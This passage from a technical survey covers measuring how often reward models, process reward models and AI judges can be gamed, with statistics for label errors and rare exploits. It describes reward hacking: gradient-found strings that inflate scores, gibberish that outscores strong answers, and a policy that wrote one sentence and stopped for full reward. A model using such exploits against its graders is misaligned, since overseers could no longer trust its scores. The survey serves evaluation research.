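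After two rounds, this search could no longer find a weakness, but others may remain. The search looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it may miss a response that both overrate. Tamber and colleagues also note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test the retrained models against standard attacks. Such tests matter because training against one attack can leave a model vulnerable to another. In Tamber and colleagues' own results, training a reward model only against gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

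*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the same approach to individual reasoning steps. It trains a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones that look correct, while training the process reward model to detect them.

### Process reward models under increasing pressure

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used fixed edits, guided search and policy training on the same kind of evaluator: two sizes of Skywork's process reward model (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen.

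Among the fixed edits, rephrasing a solution rarely changed either 7B model's score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the average score by 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork.

For the guided search, the researchers used gradients to find a string of 100 word fragments that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to competition problems. They then added the string to eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition:

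| Process reward model | Average score without the string | Average score with the string |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Eight solutions are too few to estimate a share, and average scores do not show how many solutions would pass. Still, the string clearly worked against the smallest model and failed against Qwen.

The researchers also trained a small language model with GRPO, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With Skywork 1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the language model's accuracy never exceeded about 4%. On problems from the following year, the average reward was 0.641 after training, up from 0.246 before. Rephrasing the solutions lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain from training (the 43% is the figure Gupta and Joshi cite).

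Qwen had held up against the guided search, but it failed completely when a policy was trained on its scores. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This earned a high reward because Qwen's score for a solution was the lowest score of any step, and the only step contained no mistake.

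The guided search could not have found this response, because it only added text to solutions that already contained errors. Under Qwen's scoring rule, one bad step keeps the total low regardless of the other steps. The policy, however, could leave out the mathematics altogether. A longer string or a larger budget might not have helped the search, since every candidate would still have contained the errors. Tiwari and colleagues recommend training process reward models against such attacks, but did not test whether this would help.

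### Whether nonsense counts as realistic

Zhang and colleagues drew their training prompts from real conversations, but their policies learned to produce responses that no person would write. The responses mix fragments of several languages with code and repeat themselves at length. On a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, all 800 responses from one version of the attack scored higher than GPT-5's answers, with an average of 43.8 compared with 17.5. Random strings of word fragments never beat GPT-5's answers, so the reward model was not just giving high scores to anything unfamiliar.

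Whether such responses belong in $A(x)$ depends on who will submit them. An author can't submit gibberish to a conference where people also read the papers. But people may not read what a policy writes during training, and the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments learned to write long stretches of meaningless text.

But the policies of Zhang and colleagues generated ordinary language, and a fixed substitution turned it into gibberish by replacing each word fragment with another before the text reached the reward model. This made the gibberish easier to find, because an ordinary policy would have to write it directly, which it would almost never do by chance.

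Many training methods also penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved. If the original policy gives some response with probability $p$, then always giving that response to the input costs

$$\beta \log \frac{1}{p}$$

With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty for switching to a blank response that originally appeared once in 1,000 tries is about 0.14 points of reward. If a string of gibberish had 2,000 word fragments, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, the penalty for switching to it would be about 396 points, far more than the 26 points by which the gibberish beat GPT-5. The penalty would therefore outweigh the gain from gibberish but would hardly discourage the blank response. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty to zero.

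Testers can therefore limit the search to responses that a real policy is reasonably likely to produce. The simplest way is to sample from that policy, because a response that usually turns up within $n$ samples has a probability of roughly $1/n$ or more. Rao and colleagues show that training a policy to reliably produce a response it originally produced once in $n$ tries requires a KL divergence of about $\log n$, so a policy may need to change fairly little to learn even a rare response.

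A limit on fluency is more suitable when people will see the responses, but it may not reduce the share much. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, plausible word swaps produced much more readable text than the other edits and succeeded slightly more often. The limit can even raise the measured share if it steers the search towards better candidates.

Requiring the attacker to keep the original meaning can make a much larger difference. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 8.0% of Jev's correct verdicts and swapping synonyms changed 9.1%, while inserting a fluent but flawed argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2%. A study that allowed only paraphrases would have missed most of this weakness, even though a policy or a person could easily write a flawed argument.

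Reporting the share under more than one limit lets readers choose the figure that fits their use. For reinforcement learning, likelihood under the starting policy is a better limit than fluency, because a fluency check might discard a response containing only "{", which a policy could learn to write.

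## Checking the labels and calculating the share

When the gold label wrongly marks a good response as bad, a search may count that response as a success even though nobody has gamed the evaluator. These mistakes accumulate because the search looks for disagreement between the evaluator and the gold label, which an error in either can produce.

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on open-ended tasks in medicine, law, finance and science. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of things the answer should and should not contain. A separate comparison ranked the same answers without the rubric. The researchers recorded an apparent exploit when the answer with the highest rubric score fell outside the comparison's top tier and an answer in that tier had a rubric score at least 0.15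 lower.

This gave them 12,191 cases. They had GPT-5.5 re-examine each one, showing it both answers, the rubric and the judge's verdict on every criterion. They set aside 44 cases that involved leftovers from earlier rubric repairs. In 17% of the rest, or about 2,070 cases, the rubric's ranking was defensible because the supposed exploit was at least as good as the other answer or both failed in the same way. The figure was 12% in the runs on medical tasks and 24% in the others.

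The comparison tended to rank longer or tidier answers higher, and it could not check statutes, thresholds or arithmetic. In one tax case, it ranked an answer with a wrong threshold copied from a web page above one that had calculated the figures correctly. In the runs on legal and financial tasks, the proportion of false alarms rose from 19% in the first half of training to 30% in the second, so an error rate measured early in a search may understate the rate among cases found later. The 17% is also uncertain because a language model did the sorting, and one of the judges whose scores it was checking, GPT-5.5-Chat, was a closely related model.

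### Exact answers and responses made wrong on purpose

The cheapest way to get gold labels is to use a program that compares each final answer with a known correct one. These programs often reject correct answers, so a learned grader that accepts those answers can look worse than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that such programs had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct.

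The answer key may also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax benchmark whose answers came from a program that omitted a rule against negative amounts. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a software bug that turned reviewers' complaints about contracts into labels meaning "no violation", so an AI agent lost credit for correctly spotting missing tax clauses. The same test suite accidentally included a case that required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest answer could do. This was useful because a perfect score on the suite could only mean that something had gone wrong. A tester could add a few such cases deliberately.

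Another option is to start from a correct response and make it wrong in a known way. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) did this with 720 maths solutions. A program replaced every occurrence of the correct final value with the same slightly different number, so the reasoning still agreed with the answer. In another version, it changed one number in the middle of the solution and left the final answer correct. This second version counts as bad if the grader is meant to check reasoning, but a grader that only compares final answers should pass it.

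Planted errors are less reliable in prose. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted errors into research papers and checked 40 of them by hand. Of these, 33 were real errors, 2 were not, and 5 were ambiguous. The easiest remedy is to check the edits before the search begins. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), annotators see the original and edited text side by side and mark each edit as valid, invalid or ambiguous.

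An edit can also change more than intended. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong labels in benchmarks for judges and reward models by finding items where stronger models disagreed with the official answer more often than weaker models did. One frequent source of wrong labels was a template that paired a very short correct answer with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw. On some questions the detailed answer was still more useful, so a reward model that preferred it had not been gamed.

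The unedited response may also contain errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that an AI judge had flagged even though they avoided a planted false claim. None of the flags was a clear false alarm, and 22 of the answers contained some other error. A tester who treats every unedited response as good will overestimate how often the evaluator rejects good work.

### Expert review

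Essays, research papers and legal advice have no answer key, so the gold label usually must come from people. But experts can miss a lot when they see only the response. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) collected 132 judgements of financial documents that AI had altered. Only 14 (10.6%) raised a concern that the alteration supported. Three more called a document suspicious for reasons that applied equally to the genuine version. If these reviewers had supplied the gold labels, most of the altered documents would have been labelled good, and an evaluator that accepted them would have looked accurate.

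Reviewers do better if they have information the evaluator lacks, such as the reference answer, the original document or the exact change. They should not know the evaluator's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which pulls people's labels towards it. Mixing apparently successful exploits with ordinary responses also helps, because a reviewer who expects every response to be an exploit will tend to find fault.

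Experts are too slow to label everything a large search produces, so developers often train or prompt an AI judge to imitate them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) measures how closely experts agree with each other and with the judge, using the same scale for both, and revises the judge until the two levels of agreement are similar or progress stops. This is a sensible target for ordinary responses, but meeting it is little evidence that the judge correctly labels responses that a search selected because they fooled a similar model.

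### A stronger judge with the same blind spots

A stronger AI judge used as the gold label may be fooled by the same tricks as the grader being tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

Adding judges from other companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families and calculated that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what nine independent judges would have achieved, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric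 Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that their errors were correlated.

When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Llama-Nemotron, the success rate was 83% according to human evaluators and 24% according to a large AI judge. If the human evaluators were right, the AI judge recognised at most 29% of the real successes.

Label errors can also push the result the other way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with 6,642 human labels on chat models' responses to attacks meant to elicit harmful text. The judges were barely better than chance, although they had agreed well with people on ordinary test sets. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong label. One attack sampled so many responses that the judges were bound to flag some as harmful by mistake. They rated it the most successful attack,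 but it became the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Giving a judge more information can improve its labels more than using a stronger model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that could see the source document had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, where guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, no judge exceeded 0.587, regardless of size or price. A weaker judge with the reference answer may therefore produce better gold labels than the strongest model without it.

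The choice of labeller can change a study's conclusion. *ASSERT* (2026) reports that the measured rate of one kind of failure rose from 80% to 95% when a different model judged the same transcripts. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), people rejected 36% of the successes a judge had credited, while AI raters rejected 14%. One method initially led another by 37 successes to 13, but trailed by about 4 to 11 after adjusting for the raters' verdicts.

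### A baseline without any attack

Some bad responses pass without anyone trying to game the evaluator. In one judge study from December 2025, 37.7% of the responses labelled as rejected scored high before any manipulation, and 80.9% did afterwards. The manipulation therefore added 43.2 percentage points, and reporting only the second figure would make its effect look nearly twice as large.

Readers also need the baseline to interpret a relative increase. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that one manipulation raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of wrongly accepted responses by 7.8 percentage points, or 50%, while o4-mini's largest reported rise was 7.5 points, or 117%. The rises are almost equal in points, but the percentages differ because Claude's rate started at about 15.6% and o4-mini's at about 6.4%.

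For a fair comparison, the baseline needs as many tries per input as the attack. If the attack submits 20 responses per input, the baseline should be the number of inputs on which the evaluator passes at least one of 20 ordinary bad responses.

For a fixed manipulation, which either works on an input or doesn't, the right test compares the verdicts on each input with and without the manipulation. Suppose ordinary bad responses pass on 5 of 400 inputs, and manipulated versions pass on 12. The manipulation might have turned 10 fails into passes and 3 passes into fails. McNemar's test, which *Context Over Content* (2026) applies to judges' verdicts before and after a change, uses only these 13 inputs. If the manipulation had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so the rise from 5 to 12 is only weak evidence that the manipulation works.

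### Twelve successes on 400 inputs, and none on 300

Reports often leave out uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose a search finds 12 gameable inputs among 400 drawn at random, every label is correct and the inputs are independent. The observed share is 3%. An exact binomial interval consists of all the shares that are reasonably compatible with this count. Its lower limit $G_L$ is the share at which 12 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $G_U$ is the share at which 12 or fewer would:

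$$\Pr(X \ge 12 \mid G_L) = 0.025 \qquad \Pr(X \le 12 \mid G_U) = 0.025$$

With $n = 400$, the limits are about 1.6% and 5.2%. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 1.3% to 4.7%. It treats the uncertainty as symmetric, although when the estimated share is small, the true share can be further above it than below it.

If the search finds nothing on 300 inputs, the shortcut fails completely, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The exact method asks how large the share could be before a run of 300 failures became surprising:

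$$(1 - G)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

The upper bound is therefore about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs is an easy way to get nearly the same answer. Estimating shares much smaller than 1 divided by the number of inputs requires other methods.

The bound applies only to what this search could find, and only if the search ran. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes tests that reworded benchmark questions to see whether the scores would change. On two of the benchmarks, none of the changes reached the scoring program. A tester who finds nothing on 300 inputs should therefore check the text the evaluator received.

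### Correcting for wrong labels

Now suppose that the gold labels are imperfect. Let sensitivity be the chance that the labelling procedure reports a success on an input where the search really gamed the evaluator, and specificity the chance that it reports none where the search did not. (Both describe the labels, not the evaluator under test.) The observed share is then a mixture of real successes and false alarms:

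$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times G + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - G)$$

Solving for $G$ gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the observed share is 8%, the sensitivity 0.90 and the specificity 0.95, the corrected share is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Here is what that means for 1,000 inputs:

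| | Labelled a success | Not labelled a success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really gamed | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Not gamed | 48 | 917 | 965 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Although the labels are right at least 90% of the time in both rows, 60% of the apparent successes are false. The search failed on so many inputs that the 5% of failures mislabelled as successes outnumber all the real successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the share at which the two kinds of error cancel. With these error rates, that share is 33%, and when the true share is lower, the observed share is too high on average.

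The specificity has to describe the whole search on an input, not one response. Suppose a gold judge wrongly marks 1% of good responses as bad. If the search tries 20 good responses on an input and the evaluator rightly passes them all, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be wrongly counted as gaming the evaluator, assuming the judge's errors are independent. A longer search can raise the measured share even when it finds no more real cases of gaming.

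### The floor that label errors create

With a specificity of 0.95, a tester should expect an observed share of 5% even if the evaluator can never be gamed. An observed share of 3%, like the 12 successes on 400 inputs, would give a corrected share of −2.4%. The true share can't be negative, so the tester can't distinguish it from zero with this data.

The smallest corrected share that a test can distinguish from zero depends on how precisely the tester knows the specificity. If the specificity is known to be exactly 0.95, a test on 1,000 inputs can detect a corrected share of about 1.3% or more. If the 0.95 is an estimate from checking only 100 inputs where the search had failed, the corrected share must be at least about 4.4%. Testing a million inputs would lower that only to about 4.2%, because the specificity would still be uncertain.

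The interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend includes this uncertainty. In the example where the observed share is 8% of 1,000 inputs, if each of the two error rates is estimated from 100 checked inputs, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 8%. Checking 1,000 non-gamed inputs instead of 100 narrows it to about 1.1% to 6.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot study to find out which error rate matters more, then using most of the remaining checks to estimate that one.

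Very small checking samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for film recommendations from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A developer may only need to know that the share is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how low the observed share must be to justify that conclusion. If the limit is 5% and the labels are as above, with each error rate estimated from 100 checks, the observed share on 1,000 inputs must be below about 5.5%. An evaluator that could never be gamed would only just pass, because label errors alone would produce an observed share of about 5%.

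The best way to lower the floor is usually to have experts check every apparent success, and the example has only 80. If the experts reject the 48 false ones, 32 remain, or 3.2% of the inputs. Adjusting for the 10% of real successes that the labels missed raises the share to 3.5% or 3.6%. The experts' own false alarms then set the floor. This check doesn't find the successes that the first labels missed, so experts should also check a random sample of the inputs where the search seemed to fail.

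### When the correction itself goes wrong

The correction assumes that the error rates from the checking sample also apply in the test. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of good and bad responses changes, as long as the labelling judge's errors depend only on whether a response is actually good. But a successful attack may produce the bad responses that the judge is worst at recognising. In the Llama-Nemotron example, applying the correction with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would change the AI judge's 24% to 22%, even further from the 83% that people reported.

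*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can vary depending on which model's answers it grades. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. For one judge grading biology answers, this value was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake about elevenfold. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A gaming test should therefore measure label errors on responses from its own search, evaluator and type of input.

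Prediction-powered inference does not assume constant error rates. Experts check a random sample of the test's own results, and the tester subtracts the labels' average error in that sample from the share of successes they report. Suppose the cheap labels report successes on 8% of 1,000 inputs. On another 200 inputs they report 18 successes, but experts find 9. The labels therefore overstate the share by 4.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 3.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

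Combining cheap labels with expert checks may still give a less precise estimate than using the expert checks alone. For example, 200 expert checks alone would estimate a share of 3.5% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Adding cheap labels with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on 1,000 further inputs would raise the standard error to 1.8 points, because the false alarms add more noise than the extra inputs remove. A refined version of the method that gives the cheap labels less weight would reduce it to 1.1 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge this way only if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least 0.4. For these labels, the squared correlation would be 0.33. When the share is small, a tester may do better to put the effort into more expert checks than into more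 cheap labels.

### Repeated runs and similar prompts

If a judge's verdicts vary randomly, running it several times on each input makes the result for that input more reliable, but it doesn't add inputs. Suppose a tester runs the evaluator five times on each of the 400 inputs and gets the same 12 successes every time. Treating these as 60 successes in 2,000 trials would give an interval of 2.3% to 3.8%, which is much too narrow. The tester should reduce the five runs to one result per input, either a majority verdict or an average pass rate, and then calculate the interval from the 400 results.

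Several responses to one prompt raise the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. For groups of $m$ members with a correlation of $\rho$, the formula that Kaur applied to benchmark templates divides the number of observations by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For eight responses and a correlation of 0.53, this is 4.7, so the eight are worth about 1.7 independent responses.

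Prompts that share a template, a source document or an author also form groups. If the 300 inputs without a success came from 30 templates with ten near-identical variations each, the tester would in effect have tested only 30 inputs, and the upper bound would be about 9.5% instead of 1%.

When the correlation is unknown, a common solution is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the share each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to compare reviews of 82 papers. Each repetition drew 82 papers with replacement, along with all their reviews, and redrew the sensitivity and specificity of the AI judge that had labelled them. The resulting intervals reflect both differences between papers and uncertainty about the labels. But if a search found no successes, every redrawn sample also has none, and the bootstrap wrongly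 gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100.

### Choosing the attack on one set and measuring it on another

A tester who tries several attacks and reports the best one will usually overstate how well it works. Suppose ten fixed strings each fool a grader on exactly 3% of inputs, but on different ones. On 400 test inputs, each string will succeed about 12 times on average, but the luckiest will typically succeed about 17 times. Its apparent rate is over 4%, although it is no better than the others. The tester can avoid this by choosing the string on one set of inputs and measuring its rate on another.

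Counting the inputs on which at least one of the ten strings works introduces no such bias, because the gameable share allows a different response for each input. A tester can therefore run the whole search on every test input, as long as they settled its design beforehand. If the tester notices that the search does badly on geometry, adds a new kind of edit and runs it again on the same problems, the new figure may partly reflect quirks of those problems. A policy trained to fool the evaluator also has to be tested on prompts that were not in its training.

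The gold judge also needs validation examples that weren't used to adjust it. Arawjo notes that tools for building AI judges rarely keep the two sets separate. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with experts on 200 responses, its error rate on those 200 will be too low, and so will any floor calculated from it.

Held-out inputs are no longer a fair test once a developer has used the results to change the evaluator. If the developer trains the evaluator on the 12 responses that fooled it and then finds none that fool it on the same 400 inputs, the repair may have worked only for those inputs. Measuring how often the repaired evaluator can be fooled requires new inputs and a new search.

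## Estimating gaming too rare to appear in a sample

A test that scores one response to each of 1,000 inputs has a 0.1% chance of catching an event that occurs once in a million responses. If the test finds nothing, the zero-success bound puts the rate below about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 such events in a million responses. A training run that samples 64 responses to each of 16,000 problems gives the evaluator about a million responses to score. Over that many responses, the event has a 64% chance of happening at least once.

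Testing a million responses in advance is often too expensive, especially if people have to check the labels. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare events from fewer responses by extrapolating from the worst cases in a small test, making the event more common and correcting for the change, or calculating the probability from a model's internal structure. They developed most of these methods to study what language models write rather than how evaluators score it.

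### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely a chat model is to produce harmful output on the worst of many queries. For each query in a small test set, they estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to that query is harmful. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a $p$ of 0.001, which one sampled response would rarely reveal.

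They then convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ but has no upper or lower limit. Next, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it:

$$\log \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries exceed a higher score. The forecast for the worst of $n$ queries is the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, $\psi(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$, converted back to a probability.

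Suppose the top 1% of queries have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting harmful output, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Going from 1% to 0.1% reduced $-\log p$ by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. A straight line means that every further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another quarter:

| Number of queries | Chance of harmful output on the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
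| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

The estimate is sensitive to small differences in the test set. If the second measured value had been 1 in 500, a line through the two points would give about 1 in 7 for a million queries. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

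Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of distribution, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main test of the assumption is whether the forecasts are accurate.

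### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts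 were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. There was less room for large errors, though, because the researchers sampled at most 500 responses per query and so couldn't measure any probability between zero and 0.2%.

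These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the larger query sets came from the same source as the smaller ones. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may depend more on how the prompts in a dataset vary than on the model. If so, a tester would need to fit a new line for each source of inputs.

### The worst of n queries

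*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a query gets any harmful response, not just one fixed sentence. This chance is often small but not zero. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

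Rewording a request can greatly change its risk. One request had a 0.02% chance of getting a harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B, but the riskiest of its 25 paraphrases had a 45% chance. The researchers tested whether they could still predict the risk of new queries, using 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, or 7,725 queries in all. They used a random 30% of the queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query in the other 70%.

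Let $Q(x)$ be the risk of query $x$, and let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries with a risk of at most $\tau$. The worst of $n$ independent queries stays at or below $\tau$ only if all of them do, which has probability $F(\tau)^n$. So

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{i \le n} Q(x_i) > \tau\Big] = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of queries have a risk of at most $\tau$, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will have a higher risk. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ by counting queries in the 30% sample, and their predictions matched the other 70% well.

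The test was probably easier than predicting the risk of new requests, because the researchers seem to have split the paraphrases individually, which would put versions of nearly every request on both sides of the split. Counting also can't be used to estimate risks higher than any in the sample. The formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest observed risk, but with about 2,300 queries in the sample, up to 0.13% of all queries could exceed that threshold. If 0.13% did, the chance of meeting at least one among 1,000 new queries would be over 70%. Jones and colleagues fit a line so that they can estimate these higher risks, but they have to assume that the line continues beyond the sample.

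### Drawing rare exploits more often

Both methods need the probability of a rare output on each query. Angell and colleagues estimate it with importance sampling, which uses the same kind of weights that correct a test set for a new mix of inputs. They sample responses from an altered model $q$ that produces harmful output more often than the original model $p$, then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original was to write it:

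$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if response $y_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The altered model is the original with its internal activations changed to weaken its tendency to refuse. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The same calculation works for exploits. Suppose a policy writes a lone "{" once in 100,000 responses, and an altered copy writes it half the time. Among 1,000 responses from the copy, about 500 will be "{", each with a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. These weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Sampling from the original policy would take several hundred thousand responses to give even a rough estimate.

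Now suppose the policy also writes gibberish that passes once in 1,000 responses, but the copy writes it only once in a million. A sample of 1,000 responses from the copy will almost never include the gibberish, so a tester who runs the method once will nearly always get an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is about 1 in 1,000. About one sample in 1,000 will include the gibberish, and its weight of 1,000 will push the estimate above 100%. These rare overestimates make the average over many repetitions correct.

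Pernice and Aranguri avoid these weights by blending a model with a version of it that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. This method identified which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling did. They tested it on only one small model, and it requires a related model in which the behaviour is common.

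### EleutherAI's estimates of exploit rates

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI used importance sampling to study exploits of code verifiers, which are much closer to gaming an evaluator than harmful chat is. The verifiers were programs with planted flaws, and a secure verifier identified the wrong solutions they accepted. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, gpt-oss-20b, on some types of exploit and tracked how often it used other types.

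To make exploits more common, they trained a copy of the model to write exploits without any reasoning. They then had the copy reason about each problem, gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study, and let it finish. They weighted the results to correct for how unlikely the model was to begin that way by itself.

| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from plain sampling |
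|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The estimates became reasonably accurate only when exploits were common enough to find by plain sampling, and two of the later estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible.

The early estimates failed because the copy's openings led to deliberate exploits, while most of the model's early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits found by plain sampling involved no reasoning about cheating. The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that the flawed verifier accepted. The copy rarely reasoned that way, so the method missed the main way the model reached an exploit, as with the gibberish in the example.

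The trend in the estimates still helped predict which exploits would become common. The researchers used the first few checkpoints to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10% for 16 combinations of model and exploit type. The estimates rose faster for each of the six that did exceed it than for any of the ten that did not. The method did no better than guessing when it used openings that Claude wrote on request. Openings from a fine-tuned model of another family gave better predictions than guessing, but worse ones than the copy's openings. However, eight of the ten combinations that stayed at or below 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart. EleutherAI also used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. A developer could treat a rising estimate as a reason to look more closely at a training run, but a low estimate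 is not evidence that exploits are rare.

### Estimating a probability without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to estimate the probability of a failure without observing one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling.

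They tested this on language models with one to four layers by estimating how often a model would choose a particular word fragment as the next one. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and they measured these by running the models on more than 4 billion random inputs. Importance sampling gave better estimates than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, but it needs to find at least one input that produces the fragment.

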